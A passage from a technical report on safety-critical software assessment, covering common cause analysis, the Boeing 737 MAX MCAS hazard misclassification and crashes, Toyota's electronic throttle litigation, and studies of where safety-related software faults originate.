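The authorities' 2025 method might have exposed the weakness in the voting rule, since engineers would have had to describe which sensor errors the rule did not cover. It is less certain that the method would have identified the water, because it deals only with development errors. The flap example excludes the lever's position sensors as simple enough to test fully. Analysts might have treated the angle-of-attack sensors the same way and left the weather to other parts of the common cause analysis.

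### Hazards without a claim of independence

Common cause analysis is most useful when the safety case contains a claim of independence that engineers can test. It is less useful when every component works as intended and nobody has relied on two of them being independent.

| Case | Relevant claim of independence | Would the analysis reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 787 generator control units | The four units will not all stop together | Yes |
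| Lufthansa Flight 1829 | Sensors 1 and 2 will not be wrong together | Yes |
| A320 landing in Warsaw | The brakes and reversers will not both be late | Yes, if engineers compare both rules on the same landing |
| Mars Polar Lander | None | Partly, as a possible error in one function |
| Autopilot and autothrottle disturbing each other | None | Probably not |
| Navy aircraft firing a live missile | None | Probably not |

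The authorities also tell engineers to look for claims that are not already in the safety case. An error tree for the Mars lander could have shown that one wrong requirement for engine shutdown would destroy the spacecraft. This might have persuaded the designers to add an independent check, such as one on altitude. But the tree would not have shown that the landing legs produced a false touchdown signal when they deployed.

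The autopilot and autothrottle are harder to represent in an error tree, which is built from functions that contain errors, because each was doing its assigned job. The FAA requires manufacturers to confirm that one system's normal operation does not harm another. Common cause analysis can help them do this for physical effects such as heat, but gives much less guidance on conflicting commands. In the missile accident, analysts would have had to recognise the automatic substitution as dangerous before they could put its effects at the top of a tree.

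Common cause analysis also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. SAE International excludes security threats from ARP4761A, so engineers need a separate security analysis to find ways an attacker could trick a privileged program into misusing its authority, known as the confused deputy problem.

Nuclear regulators have faced the same difficulty. The draft report *RIL-1101* (2014) described unwanted interactions as a growing source of hazards, and fault trees and similar methods as ineffective when causes are spread throughout a system. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) lists unintended interactions and emergent behaviour among the possible sources of common failures in digital systems.

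The NRC acknowledges that engineers cannot know every way a complex digital system might fail, or predict how often its copies will fail together. Its reviewers therefore consider how the plant would respond if they did, either by not acting when needed or by acting when they should not. This makes it less important to identify the cause in advance. Aircraft designers can use the same approach, but it is harder because a reactor can usually be shut down, while an airliner needs working controls until it lands.

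## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control software

Setting a component's assurance level by its worst credible failure works only if engineers classify that failure correctly. Boeing rated the unintended operation of one software function on the 737 MAX as "major", two classes below catastrophic. That function later contributed to two crashes that killed all 346 people aboard.

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was a function of the software in the flight control computers. The false data that activated it arrived through its normal input, so poor isolation was not the problem. The 737 has kept most of its federated architecture, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

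### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack they push the nose up, so the control column feels lighter as the pilot pulls back. According to the FAA (2020), this happened only in small parts of the flight envelope, such as near a stall, but the column would have felt lighter there than FAA rules allow. Boeing addressed this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier.

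MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up:

1. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27° per second.
2. It stopped after a set amount, at most 2.5°, which took about nine seconds.
3. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again from step 1.

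The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS acted on the reading from just one. If that sensor stuck at a high value, step 3 never happened and step 4 could repeat indefinitely. Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position. If the pilots undid only half of each 2.5° command, the stabilizer would be 1.25° out of position after one cycle, 2.5° after two and 3.75° after three. The FAA found that several commands could move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to compensate with the elevator, the movable surface they control with the column.

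Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, at which a small stabilizer movement has a large effect, and limited the movement to 0.6°. During flight tests, the company found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°. Indonesian investigators noted that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019).

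### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right throughout the flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The left sensor was a miscalibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for 10 seconds. They countered this with the trim switches, but MCAS activated again about five seconds later. Extending the flaps stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. When the pilots retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and they did not fully counter the last few commands.

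The airplane had had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and flew to their destination trimming by hand. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could diagnose and correct the problem. The evidence for this was thin, because only one of the two crews had succeeded. In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency order that added the symptoms of a false sensor reading to the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

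Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right sensor's. MCAS activated twice, and the NTSB found that the pilots then apparently used the cutout switches. The stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. With the electric trim off, they could move the stabilizer only with a hand wheel, which is harder to turn at high speed or when the stabilizer is far out of position. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again. MCAS activated once more, and the nose dropped.

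### Why Boeing rated the hazard as major

Boeing had considered unintended MCAS operation, including stabilizer movement up to the full limit. It rated the hazard "major" in normal flight, meaning that it expected at worst a moderate loss of control capability or redundancy, or more work for the crew. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because of the FAA's single-failure rule.

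The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned a calculation for MCAS failures that Boeing had rated hazardous. The limit for the probability of such failures is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the probability that the airplane would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. A failure rate of 10⁻⁴ was therefore enough to meet the limit (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). The reviewers thought the FAA had intended the 1-in-1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for calculations like this one.

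Boeing based the major rating on the assumption that pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, promptly trim away the extra force on the column, and carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure from memory. It allowed them one second to recognise the problem and three to react. In those four seconds, MCAS could move the stabilizer just over 1°, which Boeing considered manageable. At that rate, the original 0.6° command would have ended before the pilots were expected to respond, while the later 2.5° command would have been less than half finished.

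The times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no studies supporting these times, and traced the three-second figure back to at least 1968. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

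Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that a flight crew would restore the trim each time. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) tested repeated activation in a simulator and found that keeping control took considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switches.

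The pilots also did not know about MCAS. Boeing had removed its description from the draft operating manual in early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds.

### One false value and several alerts

Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the extra force on the column and notice the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to the movement, regardless of its cause. It therefore did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading.

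On both accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, the false value also activated the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column. Other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crew of the earlier flight, who landed safely, worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

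The pilots were in effect the safeguard against a false MCAS command, and the sensor failure that caused the command also made it harder for them to respond. Common cause analysis is meant to find such connections, but Boeing's simulator tests could not reveal this one because they simulated the stabilizer's movement without the sensor failure.

Another alert, AOA DISAGREE, would have pointed more directly to the cause. Boeing had intended it to be standard on every MAX, but a requirements error meant it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

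### How the assessments missed the connection

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, in the certification documents Boeing submitted, MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function". This was partly because the FAA certified the MAX as a modified 737, so certification covered only the changes and the areas they affected. MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the 737 NG, but it used their readings to move the stabilizer. A false reading could therefore cause stabilizer movements that it could not cause on the NG, which has no MCAS. This made an old failure more dangerous, yet Boeing reused its earlier assumptions about how crews would handle it without formally validating them. Members of the review team recommended that future certification reviews also cover areas that affect a change.

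Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered only one scenario for these sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated this scenario catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis did not cover a false reading from one sensor while the other worked normally, which is more likely because it takes only one failure.

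The system safety assessment also fell behind the design. It covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the airplane with Revision E. Boeing did not update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. Pilots tried the revised MCAS in a simulator after the 2016 change, according to the NTSB, and Boeing kept the same rating. However, the joint reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

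The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this because the description of MCAS was spread across several documents, and different groups within the agency received different pieces. The reviewers believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate study of this new use of the stabilizer. That study would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

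### The changes made before the MAX returned to service

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, after approving these changes.

| Dangerous interaction | Change |
|---|---|
| A false reading from one sensor activates MCAS | The computers compare both sensors and turn MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time |
| One sensor's reading oscillates | The computers use the middle value of the two readings and their own previous result |
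| MCAS restarts after the pilots use the trim switches | MCAS can make only one full command each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Repeated commands overpower the elevator | A limit on total movement lets the pilots hold the airplane level with the column alone |
| A faulty flight control computer moves the stabilizer | Each computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them |
| The sensors disagree without an alert | AOA DISAGREE works on every MAX |
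| Several alerts compete for the pilots' attention | Eight new or revised procedures, and additional training |
| A short circuit connects separate trim wires | More distance between the wires |

The airlines also had to test both sensors on every airplane, and the sensor's manufacturer added a final independent check to its repair instructions.

The sensors disagreed by 20° and 59° in the two crashes, both far above the new threshold. Turning MCAS off is acceptable because Boeing rated its loss as only minor. The comparison would not detect two sensors frozen at similar angles, as on Lufthansa Flight 1829, but the limits on MCAS commands apply whatever causes a false reading. A bad sensor can still activate the stick shaker and produce conflicting airspeed readings. The pilots then have to deal with the alerts, but not with MCAS moving the stabilizer as well.

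The redesign also shows the limits of software assurance. In May 2019, the FAA's advisory board reviewed an early version of the new software and found strong evidence that it met its requirements. A more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to change those requirements and add more cross-checks. The developers worked to level A objectives, a higher level than before. Developing the original MCAS code to a higher level would not have been enough by itself, because correct code would still have applied the same rule to data from the same single sensor.

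### Was the process badly applied, or could it not see the problem?

The software's reliance on a single sensor is the best evidence that Boeing applied a sound process badly. Analysts using conventional methods routinely ask what happens if an input is wrong, and the FAA's guidance already described fail-safe techniques that would have helped. Boeing instructed its engineers to eliminate a hazard, or design protection against it, before relying on pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many places where the company's process fell short of ARP4754A, the development standard it had chosen to follow. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf.

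But some of the gaps were in the rules themselves. Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for certifying a modified airplane, which did not require re-examining the unchanged sensors. The assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance. The reviewers pointed out that testing and certification had never identified the accident scenarios, and concluded that the methods needed to get better at finding interactions between systems. They considered an airplane and its crew a complex system, in which a small cause can have a very large effect, and said the usual tools may not be enough to analyse it.

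*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that two crashes of a compliant airplane in less than five months prove that the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. The crashes show that the FAA's approval was not enough to make the airplane safe, but not that the same methods would have failed if Boeing had applied them properly. The joint reviewers' findings cast doubt on whether it had.

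The conventional process identified the hazard, since Boeing's list included unintended MCAS operation up to the full limit. Existing rules also required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive. Existing methods were therefore enough for engineers to connect the sensor, the stabilizer and the alerts.

The process could mislead more careful engineers too, because the severity rating determines how much analysis a failure receives, but engineers have to choose the rating before doing that analysis. Boeing rated the hazard as major because it assumed that pilots would cope, and that rating then required less of the scrutiny that might have disproved the assumption. Members of the joint review recommended that the FAA examine every hazard rated major for which pilot action is a key protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

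## Toyota's engine control software and the unintended acceleration litigation

Unlike the software on the 737 MAX, Toyota's engine control software was poorly isolated. Its programs shared one memory, and a bug in any of them could overwrite data that the throttle depended on. Partitioning is meant to prevent such overwriting. But several of Toyota's safeguards relied on the same program or the same input as the throttle, and partitioning alone would not have removed that dependence.

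In the 2000s, thousands of American drivers complained of unintended acceleration. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) counted 9,698 such complaints to the road safety regulator from 2000 to 2010, 3,054 of them about Toyota's vehicles. Toyota recalled cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals stuck. NASA's study and a 2013 jury trial, *Bookout v. Toyota*, examined whether the software could also be a cause.

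### How the electronic throttle worked

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve with sensors, a motor and software. The valve controls how much air enters the engine, and therefore how much power the engine produces.

Two sensors measure the pedal's position. The second normally gives a voltage 0.8 volts higher than the first, which helps the software notice if one fault affects both. Two more sensors measure the position of the valve. The engine control module contains two chips:

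- The main processor calculates how far to open the valve and drives the motor.
- The monitor chip converts the pedal sensors' voltages into numbers for the main processor. The two chips also exchange regular signals to check that both are running, and the monitor chip can cut the motor's power. Springs then return the valve to 6.5° from fully closed, slightly more open than at idle.

Five functions can influence the throttle, but only the pedal function can open it fully and hold it there. For example, the software limits idle control to 15° and cruise control to gentle acceleration. These limits work only if a fault in one function cannot change another function's results.

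NASA identified five fail-safe modes:

| Problem detected | Response |
|---|---|
| One pedal sensor fails | Limit the throttle to about 15° above idle |
| Both pedal sensors fail | Keep the engine at idle |
| A throttle sensor or the motor fails | Cut the motor's power |
| The engine exceeds 2,500 rpm with the pedal released | Cut the fuel |
| A processor fails, or the valve sticks open with a high airflow | Stop the engine |

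The main processor ran 24 *tasks*, programs that take turns running under the control of an operating system. It also had a *watchdog timer*, which resets the processor unless the software keeps restarting the timer. A reset took about a tenth of a second, too short for a driver to notice.

The brakes were a separate hydraulic system, and NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle electronics could disable them. However, an open throttle could still weaken the brakes, which were the driver's main defence against it. Their power assistance used a vacuum supplied by the engine, and an open throttle reduces that vacuum. A driver who pumped the brakes with the throttle wide open would typically use up the reserve after two or three presses. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) cites the regulator's measurements showing that holding a car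 against a wide-open throttle then took an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal, compared with 15 to 44 pounds when the vacuum was available.

### What NASA tested and found

In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, asked NASA whether Toyota's electronic throttle had weaknesses that could realistically cause unintended acceleration. NASA focused on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. Its software team worked for four months on Toyota's premises and at a law firm's offices, with access to the source code and Toyota's engineers.

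The team searched the code with several analysis tools. It also used a model checker, which explores every possible execution of a simplified version of a program, and built simulations that it compared with real cars. Other engineers tested six cars whose owners had complained, exposing them to electromagnetic fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. The fields made some engines slow down or stall, but none accelerated.

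NASA identified two ways in which the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording a fault.

The first was a pair of electrical faults that together imitated a press of the pedal. One owner's pedal contained a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal, that had connected the two sensor outputs. This fault alone could make the throttle jump by up to 15° when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, but releasing the pedal closed the throttle again. Opening the throttle without the driver's foot on the pedal would have required a second fault with a precise electrical resistance. NASA found no sign in the warranty records that this was happening.

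The second was a malfunction of the main processor's software that the monitor chip did not detect. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code for such a malfunction and found none.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but cautioned that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, was much less cautious, saying there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

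NASA's study did not evaluate how Toyota managed hazards during design. The engineers also could not check the drivers' accounts against the software's behavior, because the cars kept no record of what the software had been doing before an incident.

The code was also hard to check. In the software appendix, NASA reported that all tasks shared one large memory space "with unrestricted access", and contrasted this with the private memory that the ARINC 653 standard gives airliner software. Any task could reach 82% of the data objects. NASA estimated that checking all 9,273 shared variables by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks, at least as long as the whole software study. Toyota said it had done this check, and NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample.

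### The Bookout crash

In September 2007, Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when she found she could not stop the car. Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* reports that she pulled the parking brake, leaving skid marks 100 feet long from the right rear tyre and 50 feet long from the left. The car continued down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Bookout was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

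Bookout and the family of Schwarz sued Toyota. Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer whose team had studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also testified for them about the safety of the design, though he had not seen the source code.

### How one task could disable the throttle's safeguards

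Barr's theory concerned a task that the public trial documents call Task X. It calculated the throttle command from the accelerator pedal and the cruise control. A separate motor control task read that command and moved the valve. Barr's slides, published as *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe how a single memory error could separate the two:

1. A software bug or a hardware fault changes one bit in the table that the operating system uses to schedule tasks.
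2. The operating system stops running Task X, which engineers call *task death*. The other tasks keep running.
3. The throttle command stays at its last value, or memory corruption changes it to another.
4. The motor control task goes on moving the valve to the commanded position, so the engine keeps producing power.
5. The accelerator pedal no longer has any effect on the throttle.

Toyota had tried to protect important data by storing a second copy of each value and comparing the two, but Barr found that it had not done this for the operating system's tables or the throttle command. He also found that the main processor's memory could not detect or correct flipped bits. NASA had believed that it could, and Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA so.

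The *stack*, an area of memory for temporary data, was another possible source of corruption. It held 4,096 bytes, and the operating system's data lay just beyond it. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of the stack. Barr calculated 94%, which leaves about 250 bytes free. His figure excluded functions that call themselves, which can use an unpredictable amount. He showed that an overflow was possible but did not show that one had happened in Bookout's car.

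Barr argued that Task X's death met all the conditions NASA had set for an undetected software malfunction:

| NASA's condition | Barr's explanation |
|---|---|
| The throttle opens with the pedal released | The command is stuck or corrupted |
| The fuel cut does not act | It is part of Task X |
| The watchdog does not reset the processor | Other software keeps restarting the timer |
| The memory reports no error | It has no error detection |
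| The monitor chip does not notice | It has no reliable way to detect the death of Task X |

All five fail-safe modes were in Task X, along with the code that recorded most faults. NASA called the fuel cut a "diverse" safeguard because it limited the engine's power through fuel instead of air, but both methods depended on Task X and could fail together if it stopped running.

#### Why the watchdog could miss it

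A watchdog timer can protect a set of tasks only if the software checks that all of them are running before restarting the timer. NASA wrote that the lowest-priority task restarted the timer in Toyota's software, so the timer would expire if the processor became too busy to reach that task. Barr found instead that a routine triggered by a hardware clock restarted it.

Tests on cars fit Barr's description better, because the watchdog did not respond when testers stopped the lowest-priority task. Either design could miss the death of Task X, though, because a dead task uses no processor time, which leaves more time for the remaining tasks and makes the processor look less busy.

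Barr listed the result of stopping each of the 24 tasks. The watchdog detected the failure of only one, a task that ran every millisecond. Fifteen tasks stopped undetected in at least one test. That number overstates the danger, because eight of those tasks controlled the spark in individual cylinders, and losing one would be more likely to reduce the engine's power. Testing every combination of running and stopped tasks would be impractical, because 24 tasks give 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, combinations.

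#### The brake check

The monitor chip could sometimes detect that Task X had died by checking the brake pedal's position. The main processor sent its record of that position back to the monitor chip, which compared it with the real position. If Task X died, the processor's record stopped changing.

This check worked if the driver's foot was off the brake when the task died. As soon as the driver pressed the brake, the two positions differed and the monitor chip cut the fuel. But if the driver was already braking, even lightly, the positions matched for as long as the foot stayed on the pedal. To trigger the check, the driver then had to release the brake completely while the car was accelerating, which few people would do in an emergency.

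In one vehicle test with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the throttle stuck when Task X stopped, and the car exceeded 90 miles per hour. No fail-safe acted for about 30 seconds. These tests show what would happen if the task stopped, but not how often it would stop in ordinary driving.

Barr proposed a simpler rule, under which the monitor chip would reset the engine control module if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said the chip already had the necessary inputs and enough spare capacity, so the rule would have added nothing to the cost of each car.

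### Two pedal sensors and one converter

Koopman identified another weak point, independent of Task X. The car had two pedal sensors so the software could compare their signals, but both signals passed through the same input circuits on the monitor chip before reaching the main processor. If those circuits produced two wrong values that were consistent with each other, the main processor would accept them as a real press of the pedal.

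NASA described the same route for the signals but considered the system well protected, because either chip could stop the throttle motor. This arrangement protects well against a chip that visibly fails, but less well against false data, because the main processor cannot check the monitor chip's numbers. According to NASA, the monitor chip, in turn, did not repeat the main processor's calculations or run diagnostics on the raw sensor values.

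Koopman recommended giving each chip its own pedal sensor and converter, and having the chips compare results. A fault in one chip could then corrupt only one of the two readings.

Barr's team reviewed the monitor chip's software, which NASA had not analysed. Toyota had not reviewed it either, according to one of its employees, because the supplier did not give Toyota the source code.

### Toyota's answer and the verdict

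Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake, and had realised this and braked too late to avoid the crash. Toyota's software expert said he had found no realistic fault in the electronic throttle that would explain the crash, and he believed that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

The second opinion is hard to reconcile with the vehicle tests, unless the death of Task X is unrealistic. Koopman used published failure rates for computer chips to estimate how often faults might occur. He assumed 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours of operation and about 430,000 Camrys built each year, each driven an hour a day. Those cars would run about 157 million hours and have about 31 dangerous faults a year.

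By this estimate, some dangerous faults are likely, but it covers any dangerous fault in a chip, so it does not establish how often Task X would die. Koopman also acknowledged that the fail-safes would catch some of these faults. For comparison, NASA found about one complaint of unintended acceleration per 100,000 vehicles a year, or roughly four a year for a fleet of that size. These complaints had many causes, and drivers do not report every incident.

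On 24 October 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. Toyota settled the next day, before the jury could decide on punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013). The terms were confidential. Toyota told the Press Herald that it "strongly" disagreed with the verdict, but one of the plaintiffs' lawyers said the company had agreed not to appeal.

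Nobody showed that a software fault had occurred in Bookout's car. Barr said he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. He considered the death of Task X more likely than not, which is the usual standard of proof in an American civil trial. He reasoned largely by elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and there was testimony that Bookout had been alert and braking.

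A plaintiffs' lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, because they showed that Bookout was braking. The marks are good evidence that she was trying to stop. But a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake is also trying to stop, and if the parking brake made the marks, they do not show which pedal she was pressing.

An engineer who reviewed the trial materials for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) thought that convincing but unsound technical arguments had led the jury to an "apparently incorrect conclusion". The engineer's company had since worked for several carmakers, and Barr and Koopman had testified for the plaintiffs, so none of the three was disinterested.

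Toyota's larger payments did not establish a software fault either. It agreed to a $1.6 billion settlement in December 2012 over owners' financial losses, while denying their claims. In 2014 it accepted a $1.2 billion penalty for concealing safety defects, but that case concerned only floor mats and sticking pedals.

### What partitioning would have prevented

The strongest criticism of Toyota's design is that tasks could interfere with one another, whether or not this caused the crash. Spatial partitioning would have prevented a task from writing to the operating system's tables or to another partition's copy of the throttle command. This would have contained most stack overflows and stray writes, and left engineers with far less to check than 9,000 shared variables.

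American carmakers do not need to have their software certified, and Toyota did not claim to have followed the industry's voluntary safety guidelines. But aviation rules would have required Toyota to either develop all 24 tasks to the throttle's assurance level or separate them.

Partitioning would not have stopped every cause of task death that Barr described. The memory would still have needed error correction against radiation, as on the A320. Timing errors between tasks meant to share data would also have remained.

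Partitioning also would not have revealed that Task X had stopped. The motor control task would still have had permission to read the throttle command, and would have kept using the last one. An expiry time on the command, like the one on the oil readings in the earlier example, would have helped. Task X recalculated the command every 8 milliseconds, so the motor control task could have closed the throttle after several missed updates.

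### Fail-safes that share a task or an input

If Toyota had put Task X in its own partition, a fault there could still have disabled both the throttle calculation and the fail-safes. Koopman calls the part of a system that a single fault can reach a *fault containment region*. He argues that no region can reliably detect all its own failures, so a safeguard has to be in a different region from whatever it guards.

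Moving the fail-safes to a second partition would have solved this problem, but both partitions would still have received the pedal's position from the same converter. If the converter had wrongly indicated a pressed pedal, the throttle calculation would have opened the valve, and the fuel cut would not have activated because it works only when the pedal appears to be released.

A *brake override*, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes, avoids this dependence because it uses the brake signal. NASA considered it a broad defence because it works against electronic, mechanical and software causes. It can also help a driver who presses both pedals, though not one who presses only the accelerator. Toyota added a brake override to the 2010 Camry but, according to Koopman, put it in Task X. The override would therefore have stopped working if Task X died, even though it used a different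 input from the throttle calculation.

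## Where safety-related software faults originate

Toyota's programs shared one memory, a weakness that partitioning would have removed. Critics of partitioning can argue that such weaknesses account for only a small share of dangerous software behaviour, and that most safety-related faults begin in the requirements or at the *interfaces*, the points where components exchange data and commands. A component built to a wrong requirement can cause harm without touching anything outside its own partition, so on this view isolation would leave most of the danger in place.

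Studies of software errors and incidents give this claim some support, but they count different things and do not record whether isolation would have helped.

### Counts of errors and incidents

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz found that the safety-related errors arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because developers misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft.

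This sample has an advantage over collections of accidents because it includes errors that engineers caught in time. However, engineers run the parts together during integration testing, so it is especially good at exposing interface problems. Programmers normally test each module by itself first and correct many of the mistakes confined to it, so those mistakes would not appear in Lutz's sample.

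*Out of control* (2003), a booklet from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assigns a primary cause to each of 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. This is the booklet's second edition, but the incident analysis dates from 1995. The percentages below come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

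| Where the primary cause lay | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

These incidents were not a random sample. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, and used case studies of obvious, preventable defects. Even if the sample had been random, the true share due to specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. HSE later hired a group led by the consultancy Adelard to start work on a successor that would cover more incidents.

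Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, produced the most recent of these counts. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023) classified 47 incidents, and a 2024 conference paper, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, extended the list to 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. Prokop located the error in the code or its logic in 58% of cases, in configuration data in 16%, in unexpected sensor input in 15%, and in commands from operators in 11%.

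This is consistent with the claim about requirements, even though most of the errors were in the code, because Prokop's "code" category includes missing code. Adding code could have prevented the problem in 40% of all the incidents, and Prokop largely equates missing code with missing requirements. Only 18% were traditional programming mistakes, such as typing errors or tasks that ran in the wrong order. None came from an operating system, a compiler or a programming language.

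Prokop also found that in 85% of the incidents the software gave wrong output instead of stopping. Temporal partitioning contains programs that get stuck, but not wrong values that arrive on time.

Requirements are the largest category in HSE's table, at 44%, and a large one in Prokop's data, at 40%, but neither figure is a majority. Adding interface problems might bring the total above half, but neither classification has a category for them, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

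### How a requirement goes missing between teams

The loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 is a good example of an interface requirement that no team wrote down properly. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected touchdown, which was the signal to shut down the descent engines, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The information about these sensors got lost in stages:

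1. Engineers knew that a sensor could give a brief false signal when its leg unfolded during the descent. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, the software was supposed to ignore such signals.
2. The software requirements did not describe the false signals, or tell programmers to clear them before using the sensors.
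3. The programmers therefore did not allow for them, and the software could store a false signal as a real touchdown.
4. Lockheed Martin tested the full landing gear before launch, but a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired, so they gave no signals at all. The company corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test, Spaceflight Now reported.
5. During the landing, the software probably started to use the sensors 40 metres above the surface, found the stored touchdown and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

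Engineers found the problem the next month, when they tested a similar lander intended for 2001. Its sensors gave false signals in four out of five tests. The lost lander had sent no data during its descent, so JPL's review board could not rule out other explanations, such as a landing site too rough for the design. The board still considered the evidence for an early shutdown compelling.

The leg designers had the information that the programmers needed, but nobody made sure the programmers received it in a form they could use. Partitioning would not have helped, because the leg sensors were supposed to send touchdown signals to the software, and a partitioned computer would have delivered the false ones too. A few lines of code to clear the stored signal would have been enough, but someone had to know to add them.

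Boeing engineers have described similar gaps in airliners. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016), a study for the FAA, used eight scenarios, some from flight tests and others from airline service.

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
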